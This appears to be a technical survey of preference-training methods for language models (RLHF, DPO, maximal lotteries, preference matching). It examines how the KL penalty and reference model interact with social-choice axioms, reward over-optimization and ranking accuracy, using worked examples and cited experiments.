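This is a logarithmic pool in which the reference model has a weight of c/(1 + c), or about 9% at c = 0.1. Profile monotonicity still holds, because a response whose recommended odds rise against every rival still gains probability. Absolute Pareto holds only while the labels are clean. With the noisy labels of the A, B, C example, π̂ makes A e times as likely as B, and B overtakes A once the reference model makes B more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as A, which is not unusual for whole texts of different lengths.

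The first penalty causes more problems. To find u(y), the algorithm trains a selector to put all its weight on the rival against which y does worst. The penalty spreads that weight toward rivals to which the reference model gives high probability, so a dominated response no longer scores zero if it beats any rival. Monotonicity can also fail, because when y gains votes against a rival it already beats comfortably, the selector shifts weight to rivals against which y does worse, and the estimate of u(y) can fall.

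### Maximal lotteries

NLHF without a penalty selects a maximal lottery, which also depends only on the annotators' preferences. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it probability one. In the A, B, C example that response is A, because A beats both B and C by a majority with or without the labelling errors.

An equilibrium policy gives dominated responses zero probability. If everyone prefers a to b, a policy that sometimes produced b could gain by producing a instead. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit this observation to Fishburn, who studied maximal lotteries in the 1980s.

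*Jackpot!* tested the idea by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, to name a favourite colour, with the KL coefficient set to zero. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons. One used the earlier 60/40 profile, with red, blue and green as R, B and G. RLHF nearly always answered red, the Borda winner. Self-play preference optimization, a training method that approximates a maximal lottery, nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the majorities formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. The conditions were favourable, because the answer was one word, there were three options, and the experimenters filled 10% of each self-play batch with a uniform sample of the three colours to help training.

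Maximal lotteries have two weaknesses by the standards of this view. They ignore minorities, so a 70% majority gets its preferred response every time. Kim and colleagues also list them as failing profile monotonicity. A cycle shows how a response can lose probability when annotators rank it higher. Suppose F beats G, G beats H and H beats F, each by 60% to 40%. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Now suppose a tenth of annotators, who had ranked G just above F, move F above G. F's majority over G grows to 70%, but its probability falls to 25%. The change weakens G, the only response that beats H, so H, which beats F, rises to 50%.

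### Preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias* proposes a target that keeps minorities in view. It asks the policy to reproduce the choice probabilities implied by the reward:

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ_z e^(r(z)).

With two responses and a 70/30 split, this policy gives the minority's response 30% of the time. In the A, B, C example, A has the highest probability at about 0.665, followed by B at 0.245 and C at 0.090. Absolute Pareto holds whenever the reward respects unanimity.

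The penalty that produces this target follows from a short calculation. Suppose training maximizes Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))] for some function R. At the optimum, the derivative of π · R(π) must equal −r(y) plus a constant. Preference matching requires r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of π · R(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

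The constants do not affect the optimum, and the average of −log π is the entropy. The right objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with a coefficient of exactly one.

Whether matching is desirable depends on why annotators disagree. If 30% want a different kind of answer, giving it 30% of the time seems fair. In the A, B, C example, nobody wants B or C over A, but the policy still produces them a third of the time because annotators make mistakes. The paper therefore limits its claim to prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

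In practice, preference matching made OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produce text that hardly resembled language. Its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after KL-regularized training. The likely cause is the number of possible strings. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about e^217 strings of 20 tokens. If all but one were nonsense with equal reward, the one good answer would need a reward about 217 points higher to appear half the time.

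The proposed repair keeps the entropy term for responses whose probability under the reference model, π_ref(y), is above a threshold, and uses the ordinary KL term for the rest. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^(r(y)) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)) below it. This conditional version made the text readable again. On Llama-2-7B, its preferences between sampled responses were also closer to the reward model's than those from KL-regularized training, with scores of 1.57 and 2.23 respectively on one measure of the difference.

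The three-response example shows the drawback. With any threshold between 0.05 and 0.35, B and C qualify as normal responses and A does not. The policy becomes about 0.090 for A, 0.665 for B and 0.245 for C. A, the unanimous favourite, is now the least likely response, and its probability is lower than the 0.157 it had under the KL penalty. The paper calls its own way of identifying natural text "somewhat arbitrary".

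### What counts as one response

Defenders of the reference model have a more basic reply, that preference matching still has a default even without the repair. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over k responses is log k minus the entropy. Reward plus entropy is therefore, up to a constant, the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference model and β = 1, as *On the Algorithmic Bias* notes. The default is then the uniform distribution, which depends on what one counts as a separate response.

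For example, adding one paraphrase of B cuts A's probability from 67% to 53%. With three wordings of B in all, A falls to 45% and the three together reach 49%, so the model gives B's content more often than A's. With ten wordings, A falls to 21%. The copies tie with one another and each loses to A exactly as B did, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 still fit the comparisons perfectly. The shift therefore doesn't come from an error in the reward model. Having n wordings raises B's total probability as much as adding log n to its reward would.

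Longer answers have more possible wordings, so a uniform default also favours length. At β = 1, Llama-2-7B's responses averaged 108 tokens after KL-regularized training and between 227 and 256 after conditional preference matching. This is consistent with the effect, although responses could have grown longer for other reasons.

Copies of a response also distort the lowest-support rule, even though its formula contains no uniform distribution. Suppose the minority's response in the 70/30 split has ten equally good wordings. Each wording still wins 30% of comparisons with the majority's response, so each has u = 0.3, while the majority's response has u = 0.7. Together, the ten wordings get 3/3.7, or about 81%, of the probability. The table compares the three rules, using the noisy labels for A, B and C.

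| Rule | A, B, C | Minority's response, one wording | Minority's response, ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-support rule | 0.653, 0.240, 0.107 | 30% | 81% |
| Preference matching | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 30% | 81% |
| Maximal lottery | 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |

Copies can also change the reward when annotators disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard reward fit is not robust to near-duplicates in the comparison data. They propose weighting each response by how much it differs from the others, and show that the reward then changes little when near-duplicates are added. This does not fix the uniform default, since A lost probability in the example above even though its reward stayed the same. One could weight the default in the same way, so that a cluster of paraphrases counts as a single response, but someone would then have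 to choose a measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues suggest distance between numerical representations of the texts, which is reasonable but does not come from the annotators' preferences.

Maximal lotteries avoid the problem for exact copies. Suppose B′ is a copy of B, so that every annotator ranks the two next to each other. Then B′ has the same majority margin as B against every other response. A policy that puts 40% on B therefore does equally well against any other response if it splits the 40% between B and B′. So the old equilibrium remains an equilibrium after the copy is added, with B's probability divided between the two. If a majority slightly prefers one wording, that wording gets all of B's share, and the other responses keep theirs.

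Brandl and colleagues call the general property composition-consistency. They prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both this property and population consistency, given continuity and a few other mild conditions. Random dictatorship also keeps the total probability of a set of copies fixed, but pairwise data are not enough to determine its output.

Real paraphrases are seldom exact copies in this sense. A clumsier version of B might fall below C on some ballots, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Small departures usually change the lottery only a little, because it varies continuously with the preferences wherever it is unique, but near a tie they can make it jump from one response to another. Adding a KL penalty to the game, as NLHF does in practice, also makes the result depend on the reference model's odds again.

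### Training without a reference term

Some training losses leave out the reference model. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the model in training. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives SimPO from the reward-plus-entropy objective, much as Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-regularized objective. So in the ideal case, SimPO also has a uniform default, apart from its adjustment for length.

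Real training runs start from a pretrained or fine-tuned model and stop long before any ideal case. Suppose a reference-free run starts at the original reference probabilities, raises the log-odds of A against B by one, and stops. The odds are then e/12, exactly what KL-regularized training gives at β = 1. A would overtake B only after a rise of about 2.5. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model moves, so they have much of the effect that β has in KL-regularized training, but no formula connects them to the final odds. As with DPO, the loss doesn't directly constrain responses that nobody compared, so their probabilities depend on the starting weights and how the model generalizes.

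*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also compares two ways of pursuing the entropy objective. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, trains reliably. Online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for new responses it generates, is often unstable and over-optimizes the reward, even at low learning rates. One plausible explanation is that a fixed dataset gives the model fewer opportunities to move away from its starting point.

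## The view that the reference model is a statistical safeguard and axioms belong to the reward

Developers add a KL penalty mainly to limit over-optimization, and on a third view of preference training this is the only reason that matters. The reward represents the annotators' preferences, and the reference model limits the damage when the reward is wrong. The penalty therefore expresses no social choice, and the Pareto principle and monotonicity apply to the reward. If annotators prefer A but the trained model still makes B more likely, this view treats the result as an effect of the safeguard, not as a collective preference for B.

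### Protection against errors in the reward

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Optimization then favors text whose scores are too high. Lambert says typical results include repeated text, sudden switches of language, runs of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

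Adding a fourth response to the three-response example shows how the penalty helps. A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Suppose the fourth response is nonsense that the reference model produces once in a million times. No annotator has seen it, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5.

| Penalty weight β | A | B | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
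| 1 | 0.157 | 0.694 | 0.00006 |
| 0.4 | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.984 |

At β = 1 the nonsense almost never appears. At β = 0.4, where the penalty is just weak enough for A to overtake B, the nonsense makes up nearly 2% of the output, and at β = 0.2 it makes up most of it. Without the error, A would have had about 92% of the probability at β = 0.2. A developer who doubts the reward model therefore has a reason to accept B's lead that is unrelated to whose preferences count.

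Even at β = 1, the nonsense would still fill half the output if its mistaken reward reached about 14.7. The penalty also depends only on how rare a response is under the reference model, so it would equally hold back an excellent answer that had the same reference probability and deserved its reward of 5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against those. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the gold score rose, then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, and its effect resembled stopping training early. This supports a modest version of the safeguard view, in which the penalty limits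 how far optimization goes but does not direct it toward responses that the reward model scores accurately.

Developers have other safeguards too. According to Lambert, OpenAI also rewarded InstructGPT, an early model, for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. A variant of DPO adds a term that keeps the absolute probability of the preferred response high. If the KL penalty is only a safeguard, developers should be willing to replace it with one that interferes less with the order of A and B. In the example, they could exclude every response with a reference probability below one in a thousand and use β = 0.2 for the rest. The nonsense would disappear and A would appear about 92% of the time. Such a cut-off is hard to set for real text, because almost every long answer, good or bad, has a tiny probability.

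### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the safeguard view a more principled form in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*. In the formula for π*, the reference model is the prior, the factor e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training moves the model toward that posterior. On this reading, the penalty helps define the target, and without it, the target collapses onto the highest-reward response.

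The posterior is the distribution we get by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. At β = 1, this filter keeps every A, about 37% of the Bs and about 14% of the Cs, or roughly a third of all draws. Among the responses kept, A, B and C have shares of 0.157, 0.694 and 0.149, the same as in π*. Every response kept came from the reference model, which explains why the output stays fluent.

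The posterior is the probability that a response was B, given that the reference model wrote it and it passed the filter. This differs from the probability that B is the best response, because the prior measures how often the reference model writes each response, not how good it is.

Evidence also doesn't accumulate here as it does under Bayes' rule. If three independent judgements each favoured A over B by e to 1, together they would favour it by about 20 to 1, enough to overcome a prior of 12 to 1 against it. In KL-regularized training, more labels make the estimate of the reward gap more precise but not larger, so B stays ahead at β = 1. A Bayesian who treated the labels as independent evidence about which response is best would lower β as the number of labels grew. Developers who fix β in advance use the form of Bayes' rule but don't make this adjustment for sample size.

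### Training without the penalty

If the penalty is a safeguard against a faulty reward, developers should drop it when they trust the reward. Some have done so when training models for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty weight to zero because a rule-based checker remains as accurate when the policy moves away from the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO*, a 2025 recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the penalty on the grounds that these models have to move far from their starting point anyway.

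These choices fit the safeguard view well, but they are weaker evidence about preference training, where no program can check the answer and most developers still use the penalty.

Dropping the penalty also leaves much of the starting model's influence in place. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tended to find a policy close to the original in KL divergence, among the many that solve a new task. The divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. (They measured it from the original policy to the trained one, the reverse of the direction in the usual penalty.) Staying close to the starting model therefore has a practical benefit unrelated to the annotators' preferences, even without a penalty.

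### Which axioms an unrestricted reward meets

The view also holds that the axioms apply to the reward, so the reward has to satisfy them. When every response can take any reward, Bradley–Terry rewards respect unanimity and monotonicity if all pairs are compared equally often. Noothigattu and colleagues show that these rewards do not always follow the majority, but Ge and colleagues point out that this counterexample depends on comparing some pairs more often than others. The problem can still occur when all pairs are compared equally often. In the 21-voter profile, L gets a higher reward than M although a majority prefers M.

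In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well in practice despite failing majority axioms because developers usually have only one person label each pair of responses. When every pair gets exactly one label, the fitted reward ranks a response first if it wins all of its comparisons, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward reproduces it. Pareto can still fail. When the labels form a cycle of three responses, all three rewards are equal, even though the single label on each pair is trivially unanimous.

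This explains less than it seems to, because the "majority" on each pair is a single person. In the 21-voter profile, M beats K by 13 votes to 8, L by 11 to 10 and N by 14 to 7. If a different randomly chosen voter labelled each pair, M would win all three comparisons only about 22% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the reward follows the recorded labels, which may be far from the population's opinion.

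The result also conflicts with the view that the penalty is a safeguard. When one response wins every recorded comparison, the reward is sure to identify it as the winner, but the fitted reward then has no finite value and the KL penalty stops working.

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the reward to the majority verdict on each pair. Provided the reward is unrestricted, it then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins. If every annotator also gives a complete ranking, the reward satisfies Pareto and three majority axioms, including one that requires a response that beats every other by majority to come first.

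### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues' result on reversed unanimous preferences applies to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, fitted with any of a large class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

A numerical version of their construction shows how this happens. Six responses have two features each, and three annotators rank all six. Two annotators rank them V, V′, W, W′, X′, X. The third ranks them X′, X, W′, W, V′, V. The only pair on which all three agree is X′ and X, with X′ ranked higher.

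| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| V′ | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| W | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| W′ | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| X | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| X′ | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.365 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.194. X′ has slightly less of feature 1 than X and slightly more of feature 2, so it gets the higher reward only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The second weight is about half the first, so X gets the higher reward.

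A linear reward could have matched the unanimous preference. Weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the majority's ranking, and weights of −1 and 0 reproduce the third annotator's. (The weights that the published proof assigns to the majority do not produce the intended ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note the slip and say that it can be corrected without affecting the theorem.) Fitting the reward yields other weights because it minimizes the total loss over 15 pairs, and the annotators disagree on 14 of them. The disputed pairs mostly have large differences in features, and they largely determine the weights. The difference between X and X′ is so small that ranking the two wrongly adds little to the loss.

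Ge and colleagues use the same argument to prove the result for other losses. They start with three responses on which two groups disagree, and show that the best weights favour the first feature. They add a copy of each response at the same position, which multiplies the original loss by four and adds a constant, so the best weights don't change. Then they move the copies slightly, in a direction such that everyone prefers X′ to X but the old weights score X higher. Because the best weights change continuously, the reversal remains if the move is small enough.

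Because the reward violates unanimity, the optimal policy violates relative Pareto. It reduces the odds of X′ against X by about 5% from their reference value at β = 1, and by about 41% at β = 0.1. This is an example of the problem Halpern and colleagues warn about, that policy optimization can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward. Weakening the penalty here hurts the response that everyone prefers, whereas it would help that response if the reward respected unanimity. If the reference model favours X′ by 3 to 2, X′ stays ahead as long as β is above about 0.13, so the reference model can preserve a unanimous preference despite the error in the reward.

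The gap in this example is small because X and X′ have similar features. The general proof also relies on near-copies, so it does not show that a linear reward would reverse a unanimous preference between two very different answers.

Replacing labels with majority verdicts does not solve the problem for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto in some case. They construct nine responses with four features. The first has the value 1/5 for every feature, and each of the others has one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to zero. Majorities prefer the first response to all the others. But no linear reward can rank it highest, because its reward is always less than the largest absolute weight, which is the reward of one of the other eight. Whichever response the rule places above it, there is a set of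 rankings with the same majorities in which every annotator prefers the first response to that one. The rule uses only majorities, so it produces the same ranking for that set and violates Pareto.

Their own remedy fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it identifies the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing any unanimous preference, then picks the one with the most majority wins. This method satisfies Pareto, and a response in first place stays there when an annotator ranks it higher. It assumes that a linear reward can express each annotator's ranking.

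### Richer rewards, better data and how often reversals occur

More flexible reward models do not rule out reversals either, and Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that this holds even for transformers of any fixed architecture. They also show that reversals can occur with a single annotator if developers cap the size of the weights, which limits the reward model's capacity. Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect indirectly, because large weights produce large losses on every label that contradicts the model's ranking.

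This suggests changing the comparisons instead of the model. Each comparison is an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared, if the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two annotators weigh the features differently. If the lengths vary with direction, the reward can again violate a unanimous preference. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling the feature differences, but they may have to reweight the data or collect more to cover all directions evenly. Majority consistency still fails in this ideal setting, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there, because a shift from 49% to 51% support would have to switch the reward from one group's direction to the other's.

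Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and comparisons unchanged and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their treatment of cycles allows. Corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer could use only the linear part on new text. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong.

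They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements for people deliberating about a question. Five people ranked four statements on each question. Each trial used 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements with 768 features each.

| Method (linear part only) | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
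| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest corrections, with a charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

With real preferences, the standard linear fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences and overrode non-unanimous majorities ten times as often. The percentages count errors on the comparisons used to fit the methods, so they do not show which method does better on new responses. The methods also used fixed features. Many developers train the features together with the reward, which may make reversals rarer.

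### Whether a good reward is enough

Halpern and colleagues' objection applies even if the reward satisfies every desired axiom, because the reward matters only through the policy it produces. In the three-response example, B is still the most common answer at β = 1 even though the reward ranks A first.

Xiao and colleagues reply, in effect, that the highest-reward response is also the most probable one when β is small enough. But on the safeguard view, β must also limit the effect of errors in the reward, and the two uses can conflict. In the example with nonsense, A becomes more probable than B only when β is below about 0.40, and at every such value the nonsense makes up more than 1.6% of the output. A developer who wants less nonsense than 1.6% therefore cannot also make A more probable than B.

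The reward's axioms matter more directly when a system uses the reward to choose what people see. If the system draws five responses from the optimal policy at β = 1 and shows the one with the highest reward, A appears about 57% of the time, up from 16%. If the reward reverses the preference between two candidates, such a system shows the wrong one.

The safeguard view is harder to defend where people receive ordinary samples from the policy. It justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward may be wrong about responses the annotators never judged. That is a reason for training to hold back the nonsense, but not A, which the annotators compared directly with B and preferred. A penalty aimed at errors in the reward would be weak for responses with many comparisons and strong for those with few. The KL penalty depends on how often the reference model produces a response, so it still gives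 full weight to the odds of 12 to 1 against A, however much evidence the annotators provide that A is better than B.

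## How often trained models keep the reference model's ordering

The 12 to 1 odds against A matter in practice only if real training runs leave such orderings in place. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked a range of open models in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and found that preference training had corrected few of the reference models' ranking mistakes.

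Their measure is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other one. It covers all labelled pairs, whereas Absolute Pareto requires this ordering only for unanimous ones. For a DPO model, reward accuracy, which RewardBench uses, is the share of pairs in which the odds of the preferred response over the other are higher than under the reference model. The optimal policy in the three-response example has a reward accuracy of 100% but a ranking accuracy of two thirds, because it still gives B more probability than A.

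Chen and colleagues tested ten reference models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and four preference-tuned models, all small and old by current standards. They drew 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. Crowdworkers judged the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. Two datasets used votes by Reddit and Stack Exchange users, and one was synthetic. The Alpaca Farm validation set had several human ratings for each pair.

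Outside the synthetic dataset, the preference-tuned models almost always scored below 60%. For two of them, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, Chen and colleagues also tested the SFT models that DPO started from. In both cases, DPO changed ranking accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

### What perfect optimization would achieve

The odds identity gives the accuracy that an exact optimizer would reach. If a share α of raters prefer the winner of a pair, the optimal policy multiplies the winner's reference odds by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the resulting odds exceed one. Chen and colleagues computed it on Alpaca Farm, where four people had rated each pair. They treated a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Since they did not know β for every model, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported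 the lowest, median and highest results.

| Model | Whole response: measured | Whole response: ideal | Per token: measured | Per token: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

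The two halves of the table treat length differently. Long responses tend to have low probabilities, and raters usually prefer the longer response, which pulls whole-response accuracy below 50%. The per-token version removes much of this effect by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But models generate text according to the whole-response probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from the length-normalized ones. The whole-response figures are therefore the relevant ones for what users see.

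Measured accuracy is between 19 points (Gemma, per token) and 59 points (Llama, whole response) below the median ideal because training stops short of the optimum. Where the ideal itself is below 100%, even a perfect optimizer would keep the default's wrong ordering for some pairs. For Zephyr's whole responses, based on the median figures, the default accounts for one point of the shortfall from 100% and incomplete training for 57.

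That split probably understates the default. The lowest ideal figure is for β = 10, where even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds of the preferred response, because 1,000^(1/10) ≈ 2. Zephyr's SFT model ordered 41.5% of the pairs correctly. For the ideal to reach 90%, that model must have made the worse response less than twice as likely as the better one in at least 83% of the pairs it got wrong. Whole responses are rarely that close in probability, since small differences multiply over every token, so the published ideal is hard to reconcile with the formula.

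The per-token ideal can also count a pair as correct when the optimal policy ranks it wrongly. Suppose two responses are each 100 tokens long and the reference model favours the worse one by e^20 to 1. At β = 1, a unanimous vote adds about 6.9 to the log-odds of the better response, which is still 13.1 behind under the optimal policy. Because the lengths are equal, it is also behind per token. But the per-token calculation divides only the reference log-odds by 100, not the votes' effect, so it compares 6.9 with 0.2 and counts the pair as correct.

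The true split depends on β. At β = 0.01, a three-to-one vote adds 110 to the log-odds, which is enough to overturn most of the reference model's mistakes, so imperfect training would usually be the cause of a wrong ordering. At β = 10, the same vote adds only 0.11, and most wrong orderings would remain however long the model trained.

### Why DPO seldom reverses an ordering

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tracked how the models' orderings of 1,000 training pairs changed. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the initially wrong orderings by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen steadily, mainly because the model widened its margins on pairs it already ordered correctly.

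They explain this with a theorem. Let c = log(π_ref(loser) / π_ref(winner)), so that c is positive when the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. The trained model orders the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc).

The DPO loss is −log σ(β · (m + c)), where m is the trained model's log-odds for the winner over the loser and c is the reference model's log-odds for the loser over the winner. The ordering is correct when m ≥ 0. Every pair starts with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. For A and B, c is ln 12, so the loss has to fall to 0.08 at β = 1 before A is as likely as B, but only to 0.58 at β = 0.1.

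The theorem alone does not identify the cause of a wrong ordering, because σ(βc) is also the win rate A needs to overtake B at the optimum, about 92% at β = 1. If only 73% of annotators prefer A, the optimal policy's loss on a label that favours A is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, well above the threshold, so the pair stays in the wrong order however long training lasts. If 99% prefer A, a wrong final order means training stopped too soon.

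*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) attributes the slow correction to the size of DPO's updates. DPO weights each pair by one minus the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice. This weight starts at 1/2 for every pair and shrinks as the winner's odds rise above their reference value, even if the model still ranks the winner below the loser. For A and B at β = 1, the weight has fallen to 1/13 by the time the model makes them equally likely.

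For some pairs, training practically cannot reverse the reference model's ordering. In one HH-RLHF example, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice about VPN services and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-odds favour the short reply by 457.6. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight would fall to about 10^(−20) before the order changed. Pythia's loss on this pair, averaged over three runs, was 3.05 at the best checkpoints. A loss above log 2 means that the odds moved further toward the rejected response, so this happened in at least one run.

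HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so an exact, unrestricted fit would put almost every training pair in the labeled order at any β. A trained model that keeps many of the reference model's wrong orderings therefore hasn't reached DPO's optimum. But developers stop training early on purpose, because validation loss rises if they continue. With so few labels, stopping early helps keep the model close to the reference model, which the KL penalty was supposed to do.

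Ordering more pairs correctly does not always make a better model, either. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge Pythia's responses during DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability a model gained in pretraining. This gives some support for treating the reference model as a safeguard. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

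### Ranking accuracy since 2024

Later work has found higher accuracies on some data. Deng, Feng and Lei trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models on pairs from UltraFeedback or on new pairs built from its prompts. The models trained with DPO ordered 65% to 82% of in-distribution pairs correctly. These figures are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who required an exact ranking of four UltraFeedback responses, where chance is about 4%.

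On RM-Bench, which tests subtler preferences, the same DPO models averaged only 53% to 56% accuracy. They got about 90% of pairs right when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the models' probabilities track style more than content. The totals combine orderings that the reference model already had right with those that training reversed, so we can't tell from them how much of this preference for style came from the reference model.

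Researchers disagree about what to do with the misordered pairs. *AMaPO* adds a larger margin for them, which strengthens their updates. *FocalPO* (2025) instead concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every ranking-based method it tested improved the correlation between the model's ordering and the target ordering over the unaligned model's, although many individual pairs can remain reversed even when the correlation improves.

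### Preferred responses that lose probability

DPO can also widen the gap between a preferred response and the rejected one while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of preferred responses falls even as the training loss decreases. They call it benign when the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

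Their simplest experiments used a single prompt that asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. DPO trained the model to prefer one answer to another. Across OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the preferred answer's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

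Relative Pareto still holds for the trained pair here, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rose. A preferred response's probability can also fall under the optimal policy, as B's does at β = 0.4. But the ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model increases with its reward, so "Yes" could gain while "No" lost only if "Yes" had the higher reward.

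The experiments concern profile monotonicity, the claim that winning an additional comparison should not make a response less likely. With no comparisons, DPO would leave the model unchanged, but adding one comparison that "No" wins made "No" much less likely. The theorem about optimal policies with finite rewards still holds, but its guarantee does not extend to the policy that training produces. The experiments do not test the other kind of monotonicity, that better-liked responses should be more probable, which already fails at the optimum.

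Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to shared internal representations. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text vector along the difference between the two token vectors. If those are similar, much of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with the vector for "Yes" than with the one for "No". According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response's true win rate exceeds the win rate that the current model implies. In that analysis, a response that appears in no pair gets no update, but in a real network the probability of "Yes" can change even if "Yes" isn't in the data.

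For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with a score based on the model's hidden vectors. They trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability when the two responses in each pair were more similar, and gained probability when they were least similar.

The effect can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests, with pairs sampled from the models themselves. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in order to favor another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead.

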